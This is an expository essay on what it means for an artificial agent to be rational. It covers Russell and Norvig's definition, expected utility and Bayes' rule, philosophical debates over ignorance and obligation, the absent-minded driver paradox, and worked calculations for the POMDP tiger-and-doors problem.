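# What it means for an artificial agent to be rational

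## What an agent is and what the definition says

In artificial intelligence, a rational agent is a system that, given everything it has perceived so far, takes the action with the highest expected score on a stated measure of success. The standard textbook version of this definition comes from Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*, chapter 2 of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. It applies to systems that have little else in common, such as a chess program, a refinery controller, a robot on a conveyor line or a language tutor that works through a keyboard. A designer can use it to work out what any of these systems should do in a given situation, but it doesn't specify how the system's internal machinery should produce that action.

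### Agents, functions and programs

Russell and Norvig define an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. A person has eyes and hands, a robot has cameras and motors, and software receives and outputs strings of bits. A percept is what the sensors deliver at one moment, and the percept sequence is everything the agent has perceived so far, in order. The environment is whatever lies on the other side of the sensors and effectors. Its state changes, partly because of what the agent does, and the agent may perceive only part of each state.

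The phrase "can view as" is deliberate. One can view a clock as an inanimate object or as a simple agent whose action is to move its hands. It is a degenerate agent because it has no sensors, so its percept sequence is empty. If its owner flies from California to Australia, the clock keeps showing Californian time. Russell and Norvig still call it rational, since it cannot perceive the change of time zone and so cannot act on it. In the third edition's version of the chapter, also titled *Intelligent Agents*, they add the example of a pocket calculator, which one could describe as choosing to display "4" on perceiving "2 + 2 =", but they concede that this description hardly helps anyone understand calculators.

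Whether a system is an agent may depend on how one looks at it. Abel and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that the question has no answer until someone has made four choices: where the system ends and its surroundings begin, what makes the system the source of its own action, what counts as pursuing a goal, and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this would make agency part of the observer's perspective rather than an objective feature of the system. It proposes sorting systems into three ordered classes by how they process information, and holds that only systems in the highest class can be agents. The dispute matters more for detecting agents than for assessing rationality. Once percepts, actions and success are defined, one can ask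 whether a system's actions are the right ones, and for the clock the answer is the same whether or not it is really an agent.

Because an agent can act only on what it has perceived and what its designer built in, a table can describe its behaviour completely by listing an action for every possible percept sequence. That mapping is the agent function. The agent program is the code that implements the function on a particular machine. The two can be very different, as a calculator's square-root key shows. The percept is a number x, and the right action is to display the positive number z whose square is x, accurate to about fifteen decimal places. The table pairs 1.0 with 1.000000000000000, 1.5 with 1.224744871391589, and so on for every number the keys can enter. A program of a few lines can produce these answers without storing the table. It starts from the guess z = 1 and repeatedly replaces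 z with z − (z² − x)/(2z), which is Newton's method, until z² is close enough to x. For x = 1.5, the next three guesses are 1.25, 1.225 and 1.2247449, and the third agrees with the table to seven decimal places.

For harder tasks, nobody could build the table. Russell and Norvig estimate that a chess player's table would need about 35¹⁰⁰ entries, a number with more than 150 digits. They also point out that an agent that only looks up its answers would fail as soon as the environment changed in a way its designer had not foreseen. A practical program receives one percept at a time and keeps in memory whatever it will need from earlier ones.

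Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* formally distinguishes an agent function from the program that implements it. An agent function maps each history of percepts to an action, and a program l running on a machine M implements one such function, Agent(l, M). For many agent functions, no program on M can produce each action in time, so the paper proposes bounded optimality. An agent is bounded-optimal if its program does best among those M can run.

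### The definition and its formula

The 1995 definition runs as follows. For each possible percept sequence, an ideal rational agent does whatever has the highest expected performance, judged on the evidence in that sequence together with the agent's built-in knowledge. What is rational at a given time therefore depends on four things:

- the performance measure, which fixes the degree of success;
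- the percept sequence so far;
- what the agent already knows about its environment;
- the actions it can perform.

The outcome is not one of the four factors, so a pedestrian may have been rational to cross a quiet street even if a falling aircraft door killed them.

The wording has barely changed since. In the current, fourth edition of *Artificial Intelligence* (Russell and Norvig, 2020), as reproduced in the study notes *FAIKR Intelligent Agents*, the agent "should select an action that is expected to maximize its performance measure". The word "ideal" is gone and the third item on the list is now "prior knowledge", but both changes were already in the third edition and neither alters the substance. The fourth edition does name consequentialism, which judges behaviour by its consequences, as the moral theory behind the definition.

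To turn the definition into a formula, let e be the percept sequence, s a possible state of the world, and U(a, s) the score that action a earns if s is the true state. The rational action after e is then the a that maximises

Σₛ P(s | e) · U(a, s)

This sum is the expected value of the action, the average of its possible scores with each weighted by its probability. The probabilities P(s | e) make up the agent's belief state. They come from the prior P(s), the probabilities the agent held before it perceived anything, by way of Bayes' rule:

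P(s | e) = P(e | s) · P(s) / P(e)

A state gains probability when the evidence is more likely under it than under the alternatives. Dividing by P(e), the overall probability of the evidence, makes the probabilities sum to one.

Suppose a controller decides each evening whether to heat a greenhouse. Heating uses 10 points' worth of fuel whether or not there is a frost. With the heater off, a frost does 40 points of damage and a mild night does none. Frost comes on one night in five, so leaving the heater off has an expected value of 0.2 × (−40) = −8. This is higher than the −10 for heating, so the controller leaves the heater off.

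Now suppose the controller has an outdoor thermometer, and the temperature drops quickly at dusk before 80% of frosts and 20% of mild nights. After a quick drop, the probability of frost is (0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.5. Leaving the heater off is now worth −20, so the rational action is to heat. That decision is still right even if the night turns out mild and the fuel is wasted. After a slow drop, the probability of frost falls to about 0.06, so the heater stays off.

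When an agent is scored over many steps, someone has to decide how much later rewards count. Discounting multiplies a reward by a fixed factor γ, between 0 and 1, for each step of delay, so the total is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. With γ = 0.9, one point at every step forever adds up to 10, so a designer can compare agents that have no fixed end date. The factor can also change what is rational. Suppose the greenhouse owner counts frost damage only at harvest, seven weeks off, and discounts by a factor of 0.9 a week. The 40 points shrink to about 19, half of that is 9.6, and after a quick drop in temperature the heater should now stay off. With harvest six weeks off, the figure is 10.6 and the heater should go on. Discounting is an optional part of the performance measure, and the definition does not mention it. Russell and Norvig want performance measured over the long run, because a score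 taken after the first hour favours agents that start fast and then idle. A steep discount favours them in much the same way.

Over many steps the thing to choose is a policy, a complete rule for acting. Russell and Subramanian let U score the whole history of states that an agent function f produces in an environment E. They write V(f, E) for that score, and average it over the environments the designer thinks possible:

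V(f) = Σ_E p(E) · V(f, E)

A perfectly rational agent has the f with the highest average score. Because the score is for the whole history, actions such as looking or asking, which may gain nothing by themselves, are worth taking when they make later actions in the same history go better.

### Where the definition came from

The mathematician Daniel Bernoulli proposed in 1738 that people should value a gamble by the expected utility of the winnings, meaning how much the money would be worth to them, rather than by the expected sum of money. According to Zappia's *Ramsey and Expected Utility Theory* (2026), the economists Jevons and Marshall agreed that each extra pound is worth less than the last, but they rejected Bernoulli's rule because they argued that nobody could separate the utility of the prizes from the pleasure or displeasure of gambling.

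The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey found a way round this in an essay that he wrote in 1926 and that appeared in 1931, after his death. He inferred both utilities and probabilities from a person's choices between bets. First he looked for an event E such that the person does not care whether a bet pays prize A if E happens and B if it does not, or the other way round. For that person E has probability 1/2. Bets on E then reveal which differences in utility are equal, and from these Ramsey could build a numerical scale u. With the scale in hand he could measure the probability of any other event F. If the person is indifferent between receiving C for certain and a bet that pays A if F happens and B otherwise, then the probability of F is

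(u(C) − u(B)) / (u(A) − u(B))

Ramsey also argued that anyone whose degrees of belief broke the laws of probability would accept a set of bets that lost money whatever happened.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, apparently unaware of Ramsey's work, supplied axioms in the 1940s for gambles whose probabilities are given. Leonard Savage extended the result in 1954 to probabilities that are personal judgements. They proved that a person whose preferences are consistent, in the sense of satisfying the axioms, chooses as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. The lecture slides *Rational Decisions* show how an agent can lose money by breaking one axiom. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a cent for each swap to the option it prefers, and after three swaps it has what it started with and three cents less.

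Artificial intelligence began with a different notion of rationality. Russell and Subramanian trace it to John McCarthy, who proposed in 1958 that an agent take any action it believes is guaranteed to achieve one of its goals. In *The Knowledge Level*, Newell (1980) restated this as a "principle of rationality", under which an agent selects an action if it knows the action will lead to one of its goals. If two actions both lead to the goal, they are equally acceptable, and Newell remarked that the principle contains no notion of "best". Under this principle, a greenhouse controller whose only goal is to keep the crop alive would heat the greenhouse every night of the year. If it also had the goal of burning no fuel, no action would achieve both goals, and the principle would not determine which action to select.

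Newell knew this and listed expected-value calculations among the available extensions, but he doubted that any extension would settle every case. His stronger objection was that utility theory determines the action only by assuming a complete set of preferences over all outcomes from the outset. In his view, that gave up on explaining how knowledge connects actions to goals. He was right that utility theory assumes these preferences, since the formula above takes U as given. Russell and Norvig's definition also requires somebody to supply a performance measure that ranks every outcome.

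### Autonomy and the dung beetle

A machine's prior also has to come from its designer, who may be wrong. Zappia notes that Ramsey allowed two people with the same evidence to hold different probabilities as long as each was consistent, and that John Maynard Keynes was left asking what could justify one opinion over another.

Russell and Norvig use the dung beetle to illustrate the danger of relying on built-in assumptions without checking them. The beetle digs a nest, lays its eggs, and fetches a ball of dung to plug the entrance. If someone takes the ball away on the way back, the beetle still goes through the motions of plugging the nest. Evolution has built in the assumption that the ball is still there, and the beetle never checks it. The third edition's chapter *Intelligent Agents* adds the sphex wasp, which drags a caterpillar to its burrow and goes inside to inspect before pulling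 it in. If an entomologist moves the caterpillar a few inches during the inspection, the wasp returns to the dragging stage, and this can be repeated dozens of times without the wasp changing its plan. The chapter cites no field studies for either insect, so both examples are best taken as illustrations.

Whether the beetle is irrational depends on what counts as built-in knowledge. If a false assumption counts, the beetle does the right thing given what it "knows", much as the clock does. In terms of Bayes' rule, the beetle's prior probability for a lost ball is zero, and because the rule multiplies by the prior, no percept can raise it. Russell and Norvig add a further requirement, autonomy, which a system has to the extent that its own experience determines its behaviour. (They note that the word is also used more loosely to mean "not under immediate human control".) A clock whose maker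 knew of the owner's trip and built in the adjustment would show the right time in Australia, but the intelligence would belong to the maker.

They do not ask for full autonomy from the start, because an agent with no experience and no built-in knowledge could only act at random. By the third edition, they say that a rational agent should be autonomous, because learning makes up for partial or incorrect prior knowledge.

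### Why the measure comes from outside

Experience can correct a bad prior, but it cannot correct a bad performance measure in the same way, because the measure is the standard for judging whether the agent has done well. Russell and Norvig therefore have an outside observer impose it. Their first reason is that some agents could not report how satisfied they are, and others would deceive themselves, as people do when they decide they never wanted what they failed to get. The third edition's *Intelligent Agents* concludes that an agent that graded itself could become perfectly rational just by believing that it was. For the same reason, the measure scores states of the environment, not the agent's opinion of them. Choosing a good measure is a separate, harder problem.

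The fourth edition gives a second reason, which *FAIKR Intelligent Agents* reproduces. People have preferences of their own, and their rationality lies in getting what is desirable from their own point of view. Machines have no such preferences, so the measure is, at least initially, in the mind of the designer or the users. The textbook differs here from Ramsey and Savage, who infer utilities from a person's choices. A designer cannot do that with a machine that does not exist yet. Russell puts the point in moral terms in a later essay, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, where he writes that humans, unlike machines, are entitled to pursue their own objectives.

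The agent does not need to contain the measure either. The square-root program scores perfectly, though no line in it represents the goal of being accurate to fifteen places. Russell and Subramanian treat the utility function as external to the agent and its environment. It states the problem the designer has to solve, and some designs represent it explicitly while others do not. An online summary of the current chapter, also headed *Intelligent Agents*, explains that when a design does include a utility function, this internal function is a copy of the outside measure, and maximising it is rational only if the two agree. A greenhouse controller whose internal function left out the price of fuel would heat every night, and it would be irrational by its owner's measure however well it calculated.

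## Crossing a road when the outcome cannot be foreseen

Russell and Norvig illustrate their definition with a man who sees an old friend across the Champs Elysées. There is no traffic nearby and he has nothing else to do, so he starts to cross. A cargo door falls off an airliner passing at 33,000 feet and flattens him before he reaches the other side. They argue that his decision to cross was still rational, because most such crossings succeed and nothing he could see or hear warned him of the door. Radar that could detect a falling door, or a steel cage that could withstand one, would have made him more successful but no more rational.

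The man lacked omniscience, which means knowing the actual outcome of one's actions. If s* is the state the world is really in, an omniscient agent picks the action a with the highest U(a, s*). A rational agent has only its percepts and prior knowledge, so it picks the action with the highest expected value. It would be unfair to blame an agent for missing what it could not perceive, but Russell and Norvig also have a more practical reason for preferring the standard of rationality: nobody could design an omniscient agent.

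No agent function can always choose the action that turns out best, because it assigns one action to each percept sequence, and the same percept sequence can occur in situations that call for different actions. For example, two streets may look and sound the same from the kerb while a door is falling towards only one of them. The best action is to cross the safe street and wait at the other, but any agent function gives the same action at both, so it gets at least one of them wrong. Radar would help by making the percepts differ, but there would still be other dangers the pedestrian could not detect.

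Luck, good or bad, does not affect whether an action is rational. *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness* (Mason, 2013) describes a driver who nears a familiar junction in the middle of the night. Other cars are rare, but at this speed a crash would probably kill someone. By not stopping, the driver gets home in time to send an email that may save many people a lot of money. No car is in fact coming, but the driver cannot know this. By Russell and Norvig's standard, the empty road does not make it rational to speed through. If a crash scores −10,000, sending the email 5 and stopping 0, speeding through is rational only when the chance of a crash is below about one in 2,000.

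### The truck nobody looked for

The definition may seem to reward ignorance. Russell and Norvig raise this objection with the example of a pedestrian who does not look both ways before crossing a busy road. A large truck is approaching at high speed, but it is not in the pedestrian's percept sequence, so crossing would seem acceptable. Russell and Norvig give two replies.

Crossing a road without looking is too risky. A pedestrian who has not looked has no evidence that the road is clear and must rely on what he knows about busy roads. Suppose there is a one in 20 chance that a vehicle is close enough to hit him, and that reaching the other side scores 1, a collision −1,000 and staying put 0. Crossing without looking then has an expected value of 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 1,000 = −49.05, so he would do better to stay where he is.

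The other reply is that looking was itself an available action. If he looks, and crosses only when the road is clear, he can expect almost 0.95, less whatever a second's delay costs him. An ideal rational agent would therefore have looked before stepping out. (The case of the tiger behind a door, which comes next, shows how to calculate what a look is worth.)

Each reply covers a case that the other does not. The first explains why an agent with a broken camera, which cannot look, should stay on the kerb. An agent with a working camera that stays on the kerb all day avoids the truck, but it is irrational too, because a glance would have let it cross. Both replies assume that the agent gives trucks a reasonable prior probability. A pedestrian built to be certain that every road is empty would see no point in looking before it crossed.

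Whether someone is to blame for not looking is a separate question from whether it was irrational. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2020) describes two views of culpable ignorance. On one view, people are culpable only if they were aware that they had to inform themselves better. On the other, they are culpable whenever their ignorance comes from a lack of moral concern. A driver who was lost in thought and never realised that he should check a junction has an excuse on the first view, but may have none on the second. Either way, he was irrational in Russell and Norvig's sense, because he failed to take the best action available to him.

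### The doctor and the three drugs

The rational action had a good chance of turning out best in the road cases, but it has no chance in an example that the philosopher Frank Jackson published in 1991. Mason quotes the example in full and notes that Donald Regan used a similar one in 1980. Jill, a physician, has three drugs for treating John's minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug A is very likely to relieve the condition without curing it completely. Of drugs B and C, one will cure him completely and the other will kill him, but she cannot tell which is which.

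Suppose that A is certain to bring relief, which is worth 6, that a complete cure is worth 10, and that John's death is worth −100. Jill thinks B and C are equally likely to be the cure.

| Drug | Score if B is the cure | Score if C is the cure | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| B | 10 | −100 | −45 |
| C | −100 | 10 | −45 |

Jill should prescribe A, even though she knows that one of the other drugs would do better and an omniscient doctor would never prescribe A.

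The example also shows that the option most likely to turn out best can be the wrong choice. Suppose a new study makes Jill 90% sure that B is the cure. B is now very probably the best drug, but its expected value is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, while A's is 6, so A is still the right choice. B becomes the better choice only when her probability p that it is the cure satisfies 10p − 100(1 − p) > 6, so she must be more than about 96.4% sure.

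### Whether "ought" depends on the facts

Some philosophers deny that Jill ought to prescribe A. They argue that if B is the cure, she ought to prescribe B, whether or not she could have known it was the cure. This is the fact-relative view, or objectivism. Mason reports that Fred Feldman holds this view about a case with the same structure as Jackson's. Mason defends the evidence-relative view, prospectivism, on which Jill ought to do what is reasonable given the limits of her knowledge. That usually means choosing the action with the highest expected value. Zimmerman (2006) also defends the expected-value view, and distinguishes it and objectivism from a third view, on which people ought to do whatever they believe to be best. According to Mason, one of his objections to the third view is that it implies severely misguided people would be acting rightly.

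Russell and Norvig's definition is evidence-relative. Their agent has to respond to the evidence in its percepts, and a belief formed by ignoring that evidence would not make its action rational.

Graham (2021) tentatively defends objectivism in *Subjective versus Objective Moral Wrongness*. Mason discusses an argument from Graham's earlier work, in which a man has promised Kenneth to turn on a light at 6 p.m. It is now 6, but all the man's evidence indicates that it is not. A friend who knows the time tells him that he is morally obliged to turn on the light. The friend seems to be right, but no plausible theory that bases obligation on the man's beliefs or evidence would imply that he has this obligation. Graham concludes that obligation depends on the facts.

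Mason replies that the argument begs the question, because anyone who ties obligation to the man's evidence will deny that the friend's statement is straightforwardly true. She reads the statement as shorthand for a claim about what the friend's own evidence supports. To defend this reading, she imagines a knowledgeable colleague telling Jill she should prescribe B. Jill would ask what the colleague's evidence was, rather than simply obey or answer that the claim was false given her own evidence.

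Mason's reply fits the formula well because advice is another percept. If Jill started at even odds and thinks the colleague names the right drug with probability r, then by Bayes' rule her new probability that B is the cure is also r. She should switch to B if r is above 96.4% and keep prescribing A if it is below that.

According to Smith (2022) in *Moral Decision Guides*, Graham does not want Jill to gamble, because he thinks that some wrongs are more serious than others and that a conscientious doctor will accept the small wrong of a partial cure to avoid risking the much greater wrong of killing her patient. But he holds that the "ought" in "Jill ought to prescribe A" is pragmatic rather than moral. It is like advice on the best means to an end, and the devil could use the same "ought" in choosing a plague over an earthquake because the plague would cause more suffering.

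Smith has two main objections to Graham's account. First, Graham rejects the idea of two moral "oughts" because a person deciding what to do needs a single answer, but his own account has a moral "ought" and two pragmatic ones, and the pragmatic ones can conflict because one is relative to the facts and the other to the agent's beliefs. Second, Jill ought to prescribe A even if she has no wish to act morally, so this "ought" cannot depend on what she wants. Graham later tied it to the goals she ideally should have, but Smith answers that these are moral goals, which makes the "ought" a moral one.

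The designer of a medical program doesn't have to settle much of this dispute. Graham, Mason and Smith agree that a conscientious doctor would prescribe A, and an outside performance measure sets the program's goals in any case. Feldman's answer would change the prescription, but a designer who used it as a specification would need a way to foresee the outcome.

The evidence-relative view also has a difficulty, which Mason shows by adapting another of Smith's examples. Jill again has three treatments. The patient will most likely lose a foot if she chooses the first. One of the others will cure him and the other will kill him, and this time her evidence is enough to show which is which, but she cannot work it out. She knows that the first treatment is not the one her evidence supports, but it would be reckless to pick either of the others. Mason accepts the example but does not think it refutes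 her view, since a standard can be correct even if some people cannot work out how to meet it. That is a fair defence of a moral standard, but an engineer needs a standard that a machine can meet, and Russell and Subramanian tried to supply one with bounded optimality.

### Whether there is a duty to look

In Russell and Norvig's account, the pedestrian should look because looking raises his expected score. This may be harder to explain with a moral theory built on duties. Holly Smith argues in *The Subjective Moral Duty to Inform Oneself before Acting* (2014) that if such a theory makes duties depend on what the agent believes, it cannot properly require anyone to gather information.

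*Subjective Deontology and the Duty to Gather Information* (Swenson 2016) describes Claire, a human resources manager who has to lay off one employee. The most just choice is to dismiss the person she believes is least productive. If she has no belief about that, the second-best choice is to dismiss the most recent hire, Max. Claire could investigate, and clearly she should. But if she doesn't, her duty will be to lay off Max, and if she does, she will have a different duty. She will do her duty in either case, so subjective deontology has to explain why investigating is better.

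Smith uses a second example to reject the reply that investigating leads to a weightier duty. Devon can promise to feed Kate's cat or Fred's goldfish, and whichever friend he turns down will find someone equally good. Breaking the promise about the cat would be worse, but that gives him no reason to make that promise instead of the other. Smith concludes that keeping a promise adds no value of its own, although breaking one subtracts some. If the duties Claire creates for herself work the same way, both her options score zero and she is not required to investigate.

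Swenson accepts what Smith says about Devon but denies that Claire's case is parallel. He compares an employer who pays a living wage with one who cannot but pays as close to it as she can. Both do what they ought, but the second falls short of an ideal, and her situation is regrettable. In his view, laying off the least productive employee meets the ideal of justice in layoffs, while laying off Max only approximates it. Meeting the ideal therefore has more value, so he concludes that Claire ought to investigate. In *The Problem of Ignorance*, Lee-Stronach (2020) argues that duty-based theories can instead use decision theory to evaluate the moral importance of information.

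Smith's argument seems strongest against a theory that scores people only on whether they act on their own beliefs, because such a theory gives no credit for having better beliefs. Swenson avoids the problem by ranking the duties against an ideal that stays the same whatever Claire believes. A performance measure that scores states of the environment avoids it more simply. If Claire's measure were the quality of the staff who remain, she would have an ordinary reason to find out who was least productive.

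### When a bad outcome is evidence

A long series of outcomes can reveal a lot about an agent, though a single bad outcome does not show that a choice was irrational. Suppose another doctor treats patients like John by tossing a coin between B and C. With one patient, he has an even chance of scoring 10 and beating Jill's 6. With ten patients, Jill scores 60. The other doctor scores 100 minus 110 for every death, so he beats her only if all ten survive, which has a one in 1,024 chance. As the number of patients grows, each doctor's average score approaches the expected value of the rule that doctor follows.

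An assessor often cannot inspect an agent's decision rule and has to infer its quality from the results. Suppose a delivery robot of sound design fails on 10% of its trips, for reasons no robot could foresee, and a faulty one fails on 20%. The assessor initially considers the two designs equally likely. A failure on the first trip raises the probability of a fault from 1/2 to 2/3, which is too little to justify a recall. But 20 failures in 100 trips are about 85 times as likely with the faulty design, and they raise the probability of a fault from 1/2 to nearly 99%. Ten failures in 100 trips would favor the sound design by about 39 to one.

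This calculation treats the trips as independent and requires the assessor to know how often a sound robot would fail, which is usually harder to establish. The right comparison is with the best agent that had the same sensors and possible actions, and that agent may fail often. Jill's rule, for example, is sound even though she never prescribes the drug that would have worked best.

Learning how a decision turned out can also improve later decisions. Mason imagines Jill learning afterwards that blood type determines which drug is the cure, and saying that the right thing would have been to prescribe B. Mason finds this a natural way to talk when the aim is to learn from mistakes, and Jill could order a blood test for the next patient. Similarly, one falling cargo door gives aircraft engineers a good reason to examine the latches, though it gives pedestrians almost no reason to change how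 they cross the street. Russell and Norvig's footnote to the story cites a 1989 *Washington Post* article headed "New door latches urged for Boeing 747 jumbo jets".

### The absent-minded driver

So far every agent has been able to use all its percepts, including earlier ones. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) shows that forgetting can have strange consequences. A man in a bar is planning his drive home late at night. The first exit from the highway leads to a disastrous area and is worth 0. The second leads home and is worth 4. If he passes both, he cannot turn back and must sleep at a motel, which is worth 1. The two intersections look the same to him, and he cannot remember whether he has already passed one. The example rules out external memory aids, such as a note on the dashboard, because they would let him get home.

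If the driver must do the same thing at every intersection, exiting earns 0 and continuing earns 1, so in the bar he plans to continue. When he reaches an intersection, he thinks it is equally likely to be the first or the second, since his plan takes him through both. Exiting now has an expected value of ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2, so he wants to change his plan. Yet he has learned nothing, since he always knew he would reach an intersection, and his preferences haven't changed. But if he is the kind of driver who exits, this must be the first intersection, and he ought to continue.

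He can do better by leaving the choice to chance. If he continues with probability p at each intersection, his expected value is

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

This is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. A lone decision-maker rarely gains by randomising. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that some fixed choice of actions is always at least as good as randomising, unless the agent can return to what looks like the same decision without knowing that it has faced it before.

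The conflict between plan and action remains, however. Let α be the driver's probability that he is at the first intersection. Once he is on the road, the expected value of continuing with probability p, now and at any later intersection, appears to be

α(4p − 3p²) + (1 − α)(4 − 3p)

Under the plan he reaches the second intersection two-thirds as often as the first, so α is 0.6. Keeping to p = 2/3 is then worth 1.6, but changing to p = 1/3 is worth 1.8. If he makes the change and applies it at both intersections, his average over many nights falls from 4/3 to 1, the same as if he always drove to the motel. The only rule he would not want to revise in this way is to continue with probability 4/9, which averages about 1.19.

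Part of the mistake is to hold α fixed while changing p, even though α depends on p. But letting α vary does not fully solve the problem, as a comment on Wei Dai's forum post *The Absent-Minded Driver* explains. The calculation then gives a best p of about 0.53, because it counts twice any night on which the driver passes both intersections, although that night has only one payoff.

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that there is any paradox. They argue that a driver at one intersection controls only what he does there and should take his behaviour at the other as given. If he expects to continue with probability 2/3 at the other, exiting now is worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing is worth 0.6 × (2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 4) + 0.4 × 1, which is also 1.6, so he gains nothing by departing from the plan.

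This solution has drawbacks, some of which Wei Dai lists. In other problems, a rule can pass the test without being the best plan. And if the driver has no way to randomise, no rule passes, even though always continuing is plainly better than always exiting. Wei Dai prefers the simpler method of working out the best plan and following it at every intersection, without asking how likely it is that the current intersection is the first.

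Piccione and Rubinstein were not persuaded that Aumann and colleagues had found the only correct analysis. In their reply, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), they ask why a driver should treat a change of mind as a single event when he knows he may soon face the same situation. They have no firm view on how to resolve the paradox, but their original paper calls commitment to the best plan "obviously the normative rule of behavior".

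The trouble is that the formula for the best single action assumes, as Savage's theory does, that the state described by P(s | e) does not depend on the choice being made. Whether the driver is at the second intersection depends on the rule he is trying to choose. (In Newcomb's problem, choosing an act and choosing a policy lead to different answers even though the agent remembers everything.) Russell and Subramanian's V(f) does not need this assumption because it scores the whole agent function, and maximizing it gives p = 2/3 for this driver. It is also the natural formula for a designer, who has to settle the agent's rule before the agent reaches its first intersection.

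## Listening for a tiger before opening a door

A pedestrian who looks both ways gives up a second to make a better decision. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) uses a small game to show how an agent can calculate whether such a trade is worthwhile. The agent faces two closed doors. A tiger is equally likely to be behind either one, and a large reward is behind the other. Opening the door to the reward scores 10, and opening the door to the tiger scores −100. The agent can also listen, which loses 1 point and correctly identifies the tiger's door 85% of the time. As soon as the agent opens a door, the game restarts with the tiger behind a random door.

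Opening a door at once has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 100 = −45. Suppose the agent listens first and hears the tiger on the left. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the tiger is on the left rises from 0.5 to 0.85. The right-hand door is now probably safe, but opening it still has an expected value of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. If a second listen agrees with the first, the probability rises to 0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²), or about 0.97, and opening the right-hand door is worth about 6.7. If the second listen disagrees, the probability returns to 0.5, and the agent has lost 2 points by listening.

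### From percept sequence to belief state

The game is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. An ordinary Markov decision process has a set of states, a set of actions, a function T(s, a, s′) that gives the probability of moving from state s to state s′ after action a, and a reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action. The agent always knows which state it is in. A POMDP drops that assumption and adds a set of possible observations and a function O(s′, a, o) that gives the probability of observing o when action a has led to state s′. The agent still aims for the highest expected total reward, usually with discounting.

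The tiger game has two states, three actions and two observations. Listening leaves the tiger where it is, while opening either door makes the two states equally likely at the next step.

After ten listens there are 1,024 possible percept sequences, but the agent does not need to tell them all apart. Hearing the tiger on the left multiplies the odds that it is there by 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7, and hearing it on the right divides them by the same factor. Only the difference between the two counts matters, so hearing left, right, left, left produces the same belief as hearing left twice. Ten listens can therefore lead to only 11 different belief states.

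In any POMDP, the agent can update its belief state b after each action a and observation o without going back over the earlier ones:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) · b(s) / P(o | a, b)

The sum is the predicted probability of the new state after the action, and the factor in front of it corrects that prediction for the observation. Kaelbling and colleagues call the belief state a sufficient statistic. If the agent has calculated it properly, knowing more about past actions and observations would add no information about the present state. Because the past affects the future only through the present state, knowing more about the past couldn't improve the agent's choice either.

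The agent has to keep the whole distribution, not just its best guess. The best guess is "left" whether the probability that the tiger is there is 0.51 or 0.97, but the agent should listen at 0.51 and open the right-hand door at 0.97.

The argument also assumes that T and O are correct. An agent that did not know whether its hearing was 85% or 65% reliable would learn about that reliability from the disagreements in left, right, left, left, so the lead alone would not be enough. Its designer could solve this by including the reliability of its hearing in the state.

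A planner that works with belief states scores an action by Σₛ b(s) · R(s, a), its average reward under the agent's beliefs. Unlike the agent that grades itself, this agent cannot raise its score by choosing what to believe, because Bayes' rule and the model determine its beliefs. Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman make this point in *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains*, which introduced the tiger problem. A wrong model can still mislead the agent. If it hears correctly 65% of the time but believes the figure is 85%, and it opens a door once it has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other, it expects to score 6.7 from opening the door but averages about −14.7.

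### How long to listen

The value of a belief state is the most the agent can expect to earn from it:

V(b) = maxₐ [ Σₛ b(s) · R(s, a) + γ · Σₒ P(o | a, b) · V(b′) ]

Here b′ is the belief state that follows action a and observation o, and γ is the discount factor. The first term is the immediate reward, and the second is the reward the agent can expect afterwards. The formula has no separate term for the value of information. Listening has an immediate reward of −1 and is worth doing only because it leads to belief states from which the agent can expect more reward. Kaelbling and colleagues consider this important because nearly everything an agent does both changes the world and gives the agent information. For example, a robot that stops to ask for directions also arrives later, and a robot that crashes at a dead end also learns that the route is blocked.

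Hahsler and Cassandra (2025), in *Pomdp*, solve the tiger game with a discount factor of 0.75 and find that the best policy has an expected total reward of 1.93 when the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door. Opening a door also starts a new game, which adds 0.75 × 1.93 to the value of opening. At even odds, opening a door is worth −43.5 and listening 1.9. When the probability that one door is safe reaches 0.85, opening that door is worth −5.0 and listening 3.9. At 0.97, opening it is worth 8.1 and listening 6.2, so the agent opens the door.

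In the policy that Kaelbling and colleagues report, the agent listens until it has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other, then opens the door where it heard the tiger less often. If hearing is only 65% reliable, the difference has to be five. The agent can follow either rule by keeping count, without calculating probabilities, so a very small program can implement this agent function.

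Cassandra and colleagues found that as they reduced the penalty for opening the tiger's door, the best policy changed first to listening only once, and then to not listening at all. With a discount factor of 0.75, the first change comes when the penalty falls below about 34 points and the second when it falls below about 4.4.

The number of actions the agent has left also affects whether it should open a door. With one action left, it should open a door only if it is more than 90% sure where the tiger is. Otherwise it should listen, which loses just 1 point. With two left, it never does better by opening a door first, because it would not know the tiger's new position and would have to use its last action to listen, with no chance to act on what it heard.

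### What a lead of two assumes about time

Kaelbling and colleagues do not state the discount factor behind their policy. *POMDP Example Domains*, Cassandra's online collection of test problems, lists 0.75 for the 1994 version of the game and 0.95 for a later one, and the planning library pomdp_py also uses 0.95 in its example. A factor of 0.75 gives the agent a strong incentive to hurry, because it has the same effect on the expected total reward as a one in four chance that the game will end for good after each step.

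Suppose instead that the agent plays a single game, opens one door and does not discount. It only has to weigh the penalty for more listening against the lower risk of meeting the tiger. For a lead of two, the listens can be counted in pairs. The two listens in a pair agree with probability 0.745, so the agent needs 2/0.745, or about 2.7, listens on average. The other rows of the table come from the same kind of calculation.

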